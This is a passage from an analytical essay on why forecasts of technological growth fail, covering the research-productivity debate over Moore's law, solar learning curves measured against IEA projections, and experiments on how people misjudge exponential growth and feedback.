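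*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) argues that this result depends on how an idea is defined. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, researchers became 18 times less productive. But the number added each year was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, so if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became 64,000 times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly questions whether exponential growth should be the default yardstick. It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 would unsurprisingly take more people than the first doubling did.

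Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim is about exponential growth. This reply is good enough for forecasting, where the question is whether constant effort would have kept the percentage growth rate constant. Guzey and colleagues agree that the unit of an idea doesn't affect the answer.

Guzey and colleagues' objection about talent is harder to answer. Bloom and colleagues assume that pay reflects ability, so a less able recruit on a lower salary adds less to measured effort. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, earned 25,000 dollars a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about 1.2 times the average for graduates. If the best engineers later left for software companies, the chip industry would have needed many more people to replace them. Measured effort would then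 have risen even if the problems had become no harder.

Guzey and colleagues show how far such corrections could go. They start from the 8-fold increase in the strict count and halve it, supposing that more semiconductor research now goes into products such as sensors and solar cells. They then suppose a fourfold loss of talent, which removes the rest of the increase. If firms have also become half as good at using ideas because of age and bureaucracy, chip research has become easier. None of these adjustments is a measurement, and they themselves find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

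To check whether the choice of firms explains the result, Nintil looked only at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, and the makers of its equipment, excluding chip designers. Their effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. The strict count took 43 years to rise 8-fold, so effort in Nintil's group grew more than twice as fast, although Nintil treats the two results as a match. Part of the difference may be that TSMC, like Intel in 1971, was still a young company at the start. The size of the increase is therefore quite uncertain, but only several large corrections, all in the same direction, would eliminate it.

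### What a fixed research staff would have achieved

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. Doubling every two years for the 43 years to 2014 multiplies density by 2^21.5, or about 3 million. The ratio λ/β in the research equation is then ln(3 million)/ln(18), or about 5.2. *GATE* also uses 5.2 for the returns to hardware research, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. That estimate is based on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

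If λ is 1, β is about 0.19. With effort fixed and an initial growth rate of 0.347 a year, the solution of the research equation gives

A = (1 + 0.194 × 0.347 × 43)^5.16 ≈ 3.89^5.16 ≈ 1,100

Density would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of 3-million-fold. Starting from the 2,300 transistors of Intel's 4004, chips would have had about 2.5 million by 2014, which the industry actually reached in the early 1990s. This calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate, because it assumes that β stayed constant for 43 years and that one equation describes the whole industry. The table shows the results for different increases in effort.

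| Increase in effort, 1971–2014 | Gain in density with effort fixed | Doubling time by 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (hypothetical) | 83,000-fold | 3.4 years |
| 8-fold (strict count) | 3,200-fold | 6.2 years |
| 18-fold (main count) | 1,100-fold | 7.8 years |
| 26-fold (broad count) | 760-fold | 8.5 years |

Even if effort only doubled, a fixed-resource forecast would have been too low by a factor of 36. The result also depends on λ, which *GATE* starts at 0.4 before adjusting for the role of human labour. With an 18-fold increase in effort, a λ of 0.4 gives a gain of about 20,000-fold instead of 1,100-fold, because extra researchers then make less difference.

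Moore made his forecast by extending a line on a graph, without stating any assumption about resources. But the line would stay straight only if someone kept paying for more research.

### Who paid?

Much of the money for research came from sales. Gray reported that leading computing companies, including Intel, IBM and Microsoft, spent between 5 and 15 per cent of their revenue on research and development. These figures cover more than chip makers and only one point in time, but if the share stays roughly the same, research budgets grow in proportion to sales. Government also funded some research. Gray describes sponsored work on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer, and says it took a decade or more to become a billion-dollar industry. He guessed that only about 1 per cent of companies' research spending went into long-term work with no product in view, partly because other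 firms often collect the profits from such work.

Computer users had a reason to keep buying computing power because, as Thompson and colleagues found, steady gains in performance take exponential increases in it. Ten times the computing power adds about 242 points to a chess program's Elo rating and makes a three-day weather forecast a third of a degree more accurate. Many users therefore bought both more and better hardware. Processor chips were about 100 times better when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol than when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but AlphaGo also used roughly 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue.

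The same finding suggests a limit on this loop. If a weather service gets the same improvement from each tenfold increase in computing power, the value it gets from better chips rises steadily but not exponentially, and the amount it will pay presumably rises the same way. The industry then needs new kinds of customers for its sales to grow exponentially. This may partly explain why research grew only 18-fold while chips improved 3-million-fold.

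Sales also had to pay for factories. Nagy and colleagues quote an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, though this rule, known as Rock's law, is often stated as every four. Bloom and colleagues count research spending, which leaves out most of this cost. Suppose the cost of a factory doubles every four years while the number of chips it makes stays the same. The number of transistors on each chip quadruples in that time, so the factory cost per transistor still halves. But if the price of a chip also stays the same, total sales have to double every four years for a new factory to take the same share of them. Some firms avoid the expense by sharing factories, as AMD does when it has TSMC make its chips.

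Guzey and colleagues point to another loop when they ask how to account for the fact that a modern chip factory could not exist without computers. Intel's engineers were part of this loop too, because they ran their layout software on machines built from earlier chips. Bloom and colleagues measure effort as spending divided by wages, so a new computer that is a thousand times faster than the old one but costs the same counts as the same effort. Better tools therefore show up as higher research productivity. Research productivity fell 18-fold even with better tools, so the problems themselves must have become more than 18 times harder. The fixed staff in the illustration also benefit from better computers every year, so their 1,100-fold gain already includes the effect of better tools, though the spending figures cannot show how large that effect was.

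### A target the industry aimed at

Some people who worked on chips explained Moore's law differently. Carver Mead, who did several early studies of it, said that it is "about human belief" and that people put energy into what they believe in (quoted in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, 2011). *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) criticises how an empirical observation became a benchmark and then "a sacred standard". According to *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the predictable doublings let chip makers plan on steady profits but discouraged specialised designs, which the next generation of ordinary chips would soon overtake. A shared timetable is useful in this industry because factory equipment, design software and customers all have to be ready for a new generation at about the same time.

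A target works only if there is a technical way to reach it. Car makers could not reach 1,600 miles per gallon just by setting a date for it. Chips are unusual because they contain enormous numbers of similar parts that still work when made smaller. Making a transistor 30 per cent shorter and 30 per cent narrower roughly halves its area, so twice as many fit on the chip. For about three decades, a transistor's power use also fell in proportion to its area, so a denser chip ran no hotter.

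Better chips were also not enough by themselves. A faster processor is wasted in a computer with slow memory, so engineers had to remove one bottleneck after another in the rest of the machine. Enough people had to buy the new computers to pay for the next factory, and because any one market eventually fills up, the industry had to keep finding new products and buyers. If growth in chips, complete systems or markets had stalled, it would have held back the other two. The loop could run for so long because all three kept growing, and the shared target helps explain why its pace was so even.

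If the loop alone had set the pace, growth would have been unlikely to stay so even for 43 years. In the illustration, growth is exponential only if a chip that is 1 per cent denser attracts almost exactly 0.19 per cent more effort. At 0.15 per cent, density would have risen about 95,000-fold by 2014 instead of 3-million-fold. At 0.25 per cent, growth would have accelerated until the formula reached infinity around 2022. Effort would have risen automatically with difficulty if companies had raised their research budgets by as much as they needed to stay on schedule. Growth in effort from outside the loop, such as from an expanding world economy, would also have pulled progress towards a steady rate, but slowly. With these numbers, closing half of any gap from that rate takes about ten years.

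Under either explanation, chip sales could still have paid for most of the research. Moore's law is good evidence that growing inputs offset growing difficulty, and that the industry's own success supplied many of those inputs. This is a weaker claim than saying that a feedback loop made the percentage growth rate rise. The acceleration that Gray found before 1985 looks more like such a loop, but Bloom and colleagues count research effort only from 1971, so their data can't show whether it grew even faster in the days of mechanical calculators and the first transistors.

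## Why did solar power outgrow its official forecasts?

Solar power is the best-known case of a technology that outgrew its official forecasts, and its feedback loop differs from the one in chips. Chip makers paid for more and more research, whereas solar panel makers seem to have gained much of their improvement from making panels. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises a group of mostly wealthy countries, made the forecasts. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* reports that in the agency's main 2018 scenario, yearly installations declined until 2035, when the world would add just 90 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, and a panel's rating is roughly the power it produces in full sun. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) gives the IEA's latest count of 2025 installations as 634 GW.

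### How making panels leads to selling more of them

Solar power grew through a feedback loop between production and price. As manufacturers made more panels, they learned to saw silicon into thinner slices, waste less of it and run much larger factories. This lowered prices, which brought in more buyers and led to more production. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey writes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that solar's unit cost has historically fallen by 20 to 25 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, a percentage known as the learning rate.

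In symbols, Wright's law makes cost proportional to x^(−b), where x is cumulative output. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20 per cent gives a b of about 0.32, and one of 25 per cent gives about 0.42. Now suppose that price stays in a fixed ratio to cost and that yearly sales are proportional to price^(−ε). The exponent ε (epsilon) is the price elasticity of demand: a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by about ε per cent. Yearly sales are also the rate at which cumulative output rises, so

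dx/dt = k · x^(bε)

where k is a constant. This has the same form as the equation for a technology that brings in its own research effort, and the same threshold. The loop alone sustains exponential growth only if bε is at least 1. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, ε has to be about 3.1, and with 25 per cent about 2.4. An elasticity of 3.1 is a lot to ask of buyers, since a 10 per cent price cut would have to raise sales by almost 40 per cent.

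The table follows an imaginary industry that has made 100 GW of panels so far, sells 30 GW a year at the start and has a learning rate of 20 per cent.

| Price elasticity (ε) | Yearly sales after 10 years | Cumulative output | Unit cost, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 GW | 400 GW | 64% |
| 1 | 51 GW | 510 GW | 59% |
| 2 | 112 GW | 770 GW | 52% |
| 3.1 | 600 GW | 2,000 GW | 38% |
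| 3.5 | 2,100 GW | 4,400 GW | 30% |

In the first row, buyers ignore the price and sales never grow, but the unit cost still falls by more than a third. With an elasticity of 1 or 2, sales rise but their percentage growth rate falls.

Solar could grow exponentially without passing the threshold because it also had outside help. If the market would grow by n per cent a year at constant prices, for example because governments keep extending their subsidies, total growth settles at n/(1 − bε) per cent a year. With an elasticity of 2 and a learning rate of 20 per cent, outside growth of 10 per cent a year sustains total growth of about 28 per cent. So a loop too weak to sustain growth by itself can still nearly triple the growth that comes from outside. If the outside help ends, sales growth slows gradually.

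The weakest part of this derivation is its assumption that elasticity is constant. When solar power costs many times as much as power from the grid, a 10 per cent price cut attracts hardly any buyers. When the two cost about the same, a similar cut can create demand across a whole country. Once panels already cover midday demand, further cuts add few sales. Buyers also pay for land, labour and the grid connection, so if panels make up a third of the cost of a solar farm, a 20 per cent fall in their cost makes the farm less than 7 per cent cheaper.

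### What governments paid for

For decades, almost nobody bought solar panels to get cheap electricity. Researchers at Bell Laboratories built the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and the early customers included space agencies, which needed power for satellites and could pay far more than a power company. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American and Japanese governments paid for research, so solar power was still drawing on outside resources.

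Feed-in tariffs are harder to classify. A feed-in tariff guarantees the owner of a solar panel a fixed price for its electricity. Germany's law of 2000 set this price at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the market price, and electricity customers covered the difference through their bills. The guarantee came from outside the loop, but it also made the loop stronger. If panels get cheaper while the tariff stays the same, new installations become more profitable, so people rush to build until the government cuts the tariff. If a government instead auctions contracts for a fixed 10 GW every year, whatever the price, cheaper panels save it money but don't increase sales.

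Chinese factories grew quickly in the 2000s to supply this subsidised demand, helped by cheap land and credit from state banks. In 2011 China introduced its own national feed-in tariff, while several European governments were cutting theirs. De l'Epine (2026), who analyses the solar market for the IEA's solar research programme, still sees "the industry push from China" as the market's driving force.

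That push has recently lost money. More than 90 per cent of major Chinese solar manufacturers report net losses, according to pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026), and the combined loss of the large ones grew from about 4.4 billion dollars in 2024 to almost 5.5 billion in 2025. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) reports that more than 70 companies have declared bankruptcy since 2024. Installations still set records in both years, so the recent growth was partly funded by money that lenders and shareholders were losing. If manufacturers had relied on profits to build new factories, growth would have slowed earlier.

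Demand for solar now depends less on governments than it did. The IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* attributes 30 per cent of the expected growth in renewable capacity to 2030 to contracts with companies and utilities and to plants that sell at market prices, double the share in the previous year's forecast. Households facing high fuel prices or unreliable grids also buy panels for their own roofs, and WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026) reports that such small systems have improved the electricity supply of about 70 million homes. These buyers respond to price, as the derivation assumes. However, most of the expected growth in renewable capacity still comes from other arrangements, such as government auctions.

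### Do panels get cheaper because people buy them?

The cost of panels would fall as cumulative output rose even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. Suppose public research lowers the cost by 10 per cent a year whatever the factories do, and that demand has an elasticity of 3.1. Sales then grow by about 39 per cent a year, and cumulative output soon grows at the same rate. It doubles every 2.1 years, and cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output will find Wright's law with a learning rate of 20 per cent, although the fall in cost caused the growth in sales rather than resulting from it.

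The analyst will also wrongly conclude that a feedback loop is just strong enough to sustain exponential growth. In this example, the measured b is 0.32, and multiplying it by the elasticity ε of 3.1 gives about 1, the value at which a loop would sustain that growth. But when cost falls steadily for outside reasons, the measured b is always 1/ε, so the product is 1 for any elasticity, even though no loop exists.

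Solar's growth fits this pattern. At the end of 2018, the world had about 500 GW of solar panels and was adding about 100 GW a year. By the end of 2025, it had 2,900 GW by de l'Epine's count, and had added more than 600 GW that year. Both the total and the yearly additions rose about sixfold, so sales were nearly proportional to cumulative output, as the equation predicts when bε is 1. But the same would be true of any steady exponential growth, including growth paid for by a government.

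Better evidence comes from changes in output that were not caused by changes in cost, such as the increase that followed Germany's tariff. The law led people to buy panels that were still expensive, factories expanded to meet the demand, and costs then fell substantially. The extra production very probably contributed something to this fall, but research also continued during this time, and manufacturing moved to a country with cheaper land and credit.

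A sudden drop in output should also work as a test, but the drop that analysts expect for 2026 is too small to have a detectable effect on costs. The IEA forecasts that installations will fall from 634 GW to 547 GW. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, Wright's law implies that unit cost will fall by 5.4 per cent over the year, compared with 6.2 per cent if installations had stayed level. Prices are an especially poor guide to such a small difference. Module prices are 10 to 30 per cent higher than in 2025, but manufacturers had been selling below cost, so the rise does not mean that they have stopped learning. For the same reason, the earlier collapse in prices overstates how much they had learned.

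Experience and outside research probably both lowered costs, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the curve. Tests of Wright's law on other technologies have the same problem. The split matters most to forecasters when policy changes, because a subsidy that raises sales also makes later panels cheaper if experience caused most of the decline, but mainly just pays for more panels if research did.

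### The record of the World Energy Outlook

The IEA publishes its *World Energy Outlook* every year, with several scenarios for the coming decades. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, graphed the yearly solar installations projected in successive editions alongside actual installations. The actual line curves upwards, while each projection starts from the latest figure and then stays roughly level. According to Koomey, the agency raised its starting point every year to match the new data but never seemed to change the trend after the projection's first year.

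A peer-reviewed study from LUT University in Finland, summarised by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer in pv magazine (2025), examined all the editions from 1993 to 2022. The agency's projections of total energy demand, which changes slowly, were largely accurate, but it greatly underestimated renewable electricity, especially solar, which was growing exponentially. General incompetence is therefore an unlikely explanation for the poor solar forecasts.

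The table compares forecasts from five editions with the latest figures. The editions use different scenarios and measures, so only the first row directly tests a main scenario's forecast of yearly installations.

| Edition | Projection | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, main scenario | Installations decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 634 GW in 2025 |
| 2019, stated policies | Solar and wind together supply more than half of the additional electricity to 2040 | Solar alone supplied roughly two-thirds of the increase in 2025 |
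| 2022, net-zero scenario | Installations peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 634 GW in 2025 |
| 2025 | About 540 GW a year by 2035 | 634 GW in 2025, 547 GW expected in 2026 |
| 2026, stated policies | Solar output of 9,381 terawatt-hours in 2035 | 2,723 terawatt-hours in 2025 |

The 2025 projection comes from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, and the 2026 figures come from Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. The two-thirds in the second row is a rough calculation. Solar output rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), while total electricity demand grew by nearly 3 per cent, or a little over 900 terawatt-hours.

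The 2018 edition was the clear failure. Seven years later, the world was installing seven times as much solar capacity as the agency had projected for 2035. In the agency's defence, the market had just stalled. China sharply cut its solar subsidies in May 2018, and that was the last year before 2026 in which global installations fell, according to the consultancy GlobalData, quoted in pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). The agency treated this stall as the start of a trend.

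### Why the projected path was flat

Koomey compared scenarios to find the cause. The Current Policies Scenario of the time let existing policies expire on schedule, while the main one, the New Policies Scenario, renewed them. Renewing policies alone nearly doubled yearly installations by 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised them by about half in the 2018 edition. A third scenario with much stronger climate policies doubled them again. Koomey concluded that the agency treated policy as the main driver of solar power, and perhaps the only one. A model built this way forecasts constant sales when policy stays the same.

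He found this hard to reconcile with falling costs. If the world added 100 GW a year for twenty years to the 500 GW installed by 2018, cumulative output would rise fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and the unit cost would fall by 40 to 49 per cent. Sales would stay level only if almost nobody responded to a price cut of that size, or if something else shrank the market at the same pace. The flat path is a fixed-resource forecast, with public support as the fixed resource, and it leaves out the new buyers whom lower costs would attract.

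Koomey also objects that if policy alone caused the past growth, the same policies should keep it going. This is less convincing, because it depends on which kind of policy the agency had in mind. If governments had achieved exponential growth by auctioning more capacity every year, holding policy constant could reasonably mean keeping the auctions at their latest size, and installations would be flat. With feed-in tariffs, constant policy means a constant price, and installations would have boomed as costs fell.

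Hidden limits in the model may also have kept the forecasts low. Koomey suspects that the IEA capped the share of electricity that could come from sources that vary with the weather. He recalls that when he and his colleagues studied the American government's main energy model, they found three layers of limits that held back wind power even under a high carbon tax. But he had no direct evidence of such limits in the IEA's model, and a cap on solar's share should take effect when solar is large, not in the first year of every projection.

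Lopez and colleagues focus instead on how the agency's model uses the electricity. Solar farms produce most of their power around midday, so they are worth more if something can store or use the surplus. The agency's 2022 net-zero scenario has 3.9 terawatts of batteries in 2050, seemingly all large grid batteries, and leaves out those in homes and parked cars. It also makes little use of hydrogen produced with surplus power. The LUT group's model has 13.5 terawatts of batteries and four times as much solar power. The limited storage and hydrogen use may well explain why the agency's long-run totals are low, but not why the path flattens immediately. Comparing two models of 2050 also can't show which is right.

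### Is a scenario a forecast?

Hoekstra told pv magazine USA that the IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts. The main scenario assumes that governments keep their current policies and add no new ones, and the agency does not consider itself responsible if readers treat the result as a prediction. Hoekstra argues that the gap between the scenarios and actual growth is too large for new policies to explain. Governments would have had to add large unplanned subsidies every year, and they did not always do so. He also complains that outsiders cannot see how the model works.

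The agency has a point, because a statement about what would happen under unchanged policies is not false just because policies changed. They changed a great deal after 2018. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, lists new support for renewables in the United States, the European Union, China and India in a single year.

The production loop gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap new policy has to explain. With 500 GW of panels and 100 GW of yearly sales in 2018, a learning rate of 20 per cent and no outside growth, the loop raises yearly sales by 2025 to about 140 GW if the elasticity is 1, and to about 210 GW if it is 2. Even at the threshold elasticity of 3.1, sales reach only about 400 GW, while the actual figure was 634 GW. Something beyond learning and the ordinary response to price must have supplied the rest. Possible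 causes include new policies, the energy crisis of 2022 and Chinese factories selling at a loss. By these estimates, the IEA's reply explains more of the gap than its critics accept.

Even with an elasticity of just 1, the same calculation has annual sales rising to about 175 GW by 2035, while the agency forecast a fall to 90 GW. The agency's forecast was therefore too low even assuming unchanged policy, unless governments were already planning to withdraw support or the market was nearly saturated.

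A lack of policy cannot explain the low solar figure in the 2022 net-zero scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that this scenario works backwards from a climate target to what would be needed to meet it. In 2025 the world came close to the scenario's 2040 peak without the strong policies that the target would require. The scenario was not an upper limit on solar, since the agency could have met the target with more wind or nuclear power. But its modellers were looking for cheap ways to cut emissions, and they evidently expected less solar than was about to be built.

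### The agency's actual forecasts

The IEA also publishes an annual report, *Renewables*, which it does describe as a forecast, so the defence that it only models scenarios does not apply to it. In 2020 the IEA forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds between 2022 and 2026. It raised this to 1,496 GW in 2021 and to about 1,920 GW in 2022, which Gabbatiss calculates as a 76 per cent increase in two years.

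Even the last of these figures was too low. The world added about 690 GW in 2024 and 800 GW in 2025, and the IEA expects 733 GW in 2026. These three years alone total more than 2,200 GW, and the forecast also covers the two years before them. The agency attributed its 2022 revision, its largest ever, to high fossil fuel prices and the policies that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That may be right for 2022, but the agency had published the previous year's 37 per cent increase before the invasion.

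In October 2025 the agency cut its forecast of renewable growth for 2025 to 2030 by 5 per cent, or 248 GW, and solar accounted for more than 70 per cent of the cut. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* reports that the agency expected 140 GW less solar in the United States, where tax credits for home systems were about to expire and the government had suspended permits on federal land, and 129 GW less in China. These two reductions add up to more than the net cut in solar because the agency raised its forecasts for other countries, by almost 10 per cent for renewables in India and by 23 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa.

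The same report forecast that solar installations would fall to just over 500 GW in 2026, and so far this looks about right. China replaced its fixed tariffs for solar power with competitive auctions, which exposed new projects to much lower market prices. According to Infobae, China's installations in the first nine months of 2026 were 55 per cent below those of a year earlier. The research firm BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW for the world in August and has since cut this to 556, close to the IEA's 547. The IEA, which had become famous for underestimating solar, predicted this slowdown well before BloombergNEF did.

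Such comparisons need care because estimates of how much solar the world installs differ. For 2025, PV Tech's *IRENA* reports a count of 513 GW by the International Renewable Energy Agency. The IEA's figure was 605 GW in April 2026 and 634 GW by November, and the industry association SolarPower Europe's is 664 GW. The highest count is 29 per cent above the lowest, a larger percentage than anyone expects installations to fall in 2026. One cause of the gap is that some countries report the power of the panels, while others report the smaller amount that reaches the grid after conversion to alternating current.

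### A flat path again

The agency's newest projections are again close to a straight line, though at a far higher level. *Renewables 2026*, published in November, projects that the world will add almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031. Solar makes up more than three-quarters of that, or about 600 GW a year, slightly less than was added in 2025. In the stated-policies scenario of the latest *World Energy Outlook*, solar output rises by an average of 666 terawatt-hours a year until 2035, compared with a rise of 600 in 2025. Output in 2035 is only 11 per cent lower in the scenario limited to policies already in force. The agency therefore seems to expect most of solar's growth even without further help from governments, which is a change since Koomey's comparison.

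Other forecasters expect more, but not a return to the old growth rates. The IEA forecasts 632 GW for 2030, BloombergNEF 658 GW and SolarPower Europe 864 GW, according to Øvrebø and RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. Lopez and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the market could be expected to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. De l'Epine thinks this is impossible until Africa and Latin America develop large markets.

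The case for a flat path is stronger now than it was in 2018, because the link between lower prices and more buyers is weakening in some of the largest markets. Solar supplies only about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, but by de l'Epine's estimate it exceeds 20 per cent of demand in around ten countries. On sunny days, operators there increasingly have to switch panels off to protect the grid, and the power they sell earns less. GlobalData attributes the dip of 2026 to policy changes in a few large countries and sees no weakening in solar's fundamentals. But policy and fundamentals are connected here, because China's fixed tariffs had shielded builders from the falling value of midday power, and the auctions exposed them to it. Cheaper batteries or new demand for electricity could restore the link between prices and buyers.

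A forecaster who had learned from 2018 to extend the curve would have done badly this time. According to SolarPower Europe, installations grew by 85 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025, an average of 40 per cent a year. Another year at that average would have brought installations to 927 GW in 2026, but SolarPower Europe expects 612 GW.

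## Why do planners hold resources fixed, and do other methods do better?

A forecaster can understand exponential growth and still be wrong about the money and people behind it. Either mistake could produce a miss like the IEA's 2018 solar forecast, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Three different errors

One error is to forecast exponential growth as a straight line, which gives figures that are too low for as long as the exponential growth continues. If something grew from 100 to 120 last year, the forecaster adds another 20 every year. If it actually keeps growing by 20 per cent a year, the forecast is only slightly low two years from the start, at 140 instead of 144, but after ten years it is 300 instead of 619.

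Another error is to extend the growth rate without considering the inputs that drive it. The forecast can then be too high or too low, because the inputs may stop growing or start to grow faster. The remaining error is to treat the inputs as constant. Even with an excellent model of the technology, a forecaster who does this will predict too little growth if the inputs grow and too much if they shrink.

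Under the research equation, these forecasts can differ widely. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and a technology at level 100 is growing by 20 per cent a year, compounded continuously, because research effort is growing by 10 per cent a year. A straight-line forecast for ten years ahead gives a level of 300, a forecast that holds effort fixed gives 400, and one that extends the current growth rate gives 739. The level the technology reaches depends on how research effort changes over those ten years.

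| Research effort over the next ten years | Level reached |
|---|---|
| Falls by 10 per cent a year | 266 |
| Stays fixed | 400 |
| Keeps growing by 10 per cent a year | 739 |
| Grows by 15 per cent a year | 1,103 |

The fixed-effort forecast is a curve, so its author has not confused exponential growth with a straight line. But if β were 1, fixed effort would also give a straight line to 300, and nobody could tell from the graph whether the forecaster had misunderstood compounding or had assumed that no new money would arrive. The difference matters because a lesson in compounding would not help someone whose mistake was about budgets.

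### How badly do people judge exponential growth?

Psychologists have mostly studied the straight-line error. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1970 to 1974, and asked them to predict its value in 1979. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would lead to about 22,000, while a straight line through the last two numbers would give 613. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

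According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people's answers in these experiments fit a model in which they multiply by a constant factor rather than extend a straight line. That factor is much too small, roughly the true factor raised to a power below 0.2. For the pollution index, a power of 0.2 turns 2.7 into 1.22, so five steps lead from 148 to only about 400. Seeing a longer series did not improve people's answers.

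Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the original experiment seriously flawed and complains that researchers cite it more and more often anyway. He also sees the affair as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential growth. The basic finding does not depend on this one study.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, for example, participants estimated how many cases an epidemic would reach in 30 days, starting from 974. At 26 per cent growth a day, the correct answer is 999,253, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90 per cent of the 115 participants guessed too low. When another 111 people got nearly the same question with the growth expressed as a doubling every three days, the median answer was 256,000, and 67 per cent guessed too low. With slower growth, a doubling every eight days, the median answer was 15,000 and the correct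 answer was 13,105, and fewer than half the participants guessed too low.

Other changes of format also reduce the error. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that it shrank considerably when they presented the process as a decreasing series. About a quarter of participants then answered the numerical versions correctly. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. Since the bias depends this much on presentation, a professional should be able to avoid it easily by thinking in doubling times or using a logarithmic scale.

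People also make this error about the recent past. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a study from March 2020 in which participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as one would expect if they assumed nearly linear growth.

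Misjudging growth may cost people money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrow more and save less, after allowing for many other characteristics. They used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s, which asked people for the total repayments on a 1,000-dollar purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and the interest rate this implied. If someone answers 1,200 dollars, the implied rate is about 35 per cent, not the obvious 20, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and on average owes only about half of it. The question therefore tests whether people notice the shrinking debt at least as much as whether they understand compounding. The link with saving is also a correlation, and people who care little about money may both save less and answer such questions carelessly.

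A low answer may not always be a mistake, because real growth usually levels off. No pollution index can keep rising 2.7-fold a year for long. Someone who expects an S-curve will give a lower figure than the pure exponential and will often be right, but that expectation can hardly explain why people misremember last week's case numbers.

None of these experiments tests what planners do. The participants had to continue a curve, usually by intuition, whereas a planner has a spreadsheet that compounds correctly. The planner still has to estimate next decade's budget and the number of engineers who will join the field.

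### Ignoring feedback can also lead people to build too much

Experiments on feedback come closer to a planner's job. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, put 49 people in charge of a simulated industry that makes machines. Many were MIT students, but some were economists or executives experienced in investment decisions, including company presidents. Each had to keep capacity equal to demand.

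The difficulty is that the industry needs its own machines to expand. It starts with a capacity of 500 units. Consumer-goods firms order 450, and the industry orders 50 to replace worn-out equipment. Then outside orders rise to 500 and stay there. Since a tenth of the machines wear out in each two-year period, capacity and orders balance again at about 556 units. On the best path, capacity rises to 630 to clear the backlog and then settles back, five periods after the change.

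Most participants built far more. One typical player ordered 150 units at first. Those orders added to demand, so the shortage seemed to get worse and the player ordered more. Demand peaked at 1,590 units, then collapsed when the machines arrived and the player stopped ordering. By then capacity had passed 1,600 units, more than three times its starting level, and it took 24 simulated years to wear down.

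Sterman scored each player by the average gap between demand and capacity. The mean score was 31 times the best possible score, or about 23 times without one extreme player. Even the best player's gap was four times larger than necessary. Only four players brought the industry back into balance before the end of the game. In 27 of the 49 cases, he found no significant evidence that the player accounted for machines already on order.

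The players also made a fixed-input assumption, but with the opposite result. They treated demand as external, although their own orders were feeding it, and mistook a temporary surge for a lasting one. Leaving out feedback therefore does not always make a forecast too low. It does when the missing loop runs from sales to research, but ignoring how one's own expansion feeds a temporary boom in demand leads to overbuilding.

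A board game with more players gives much the same result. In the Beer Distribution Game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer from the next one up the chain, and deliveries take several weeks. In week five, customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, reports that factory orders nevertheless climbed to an average peak of 32 cases a week. The teams' costs were ten times those of a simple, well-tuned ordering rule. On average, players took account of only about a third of the beer they had already ordered. Most blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

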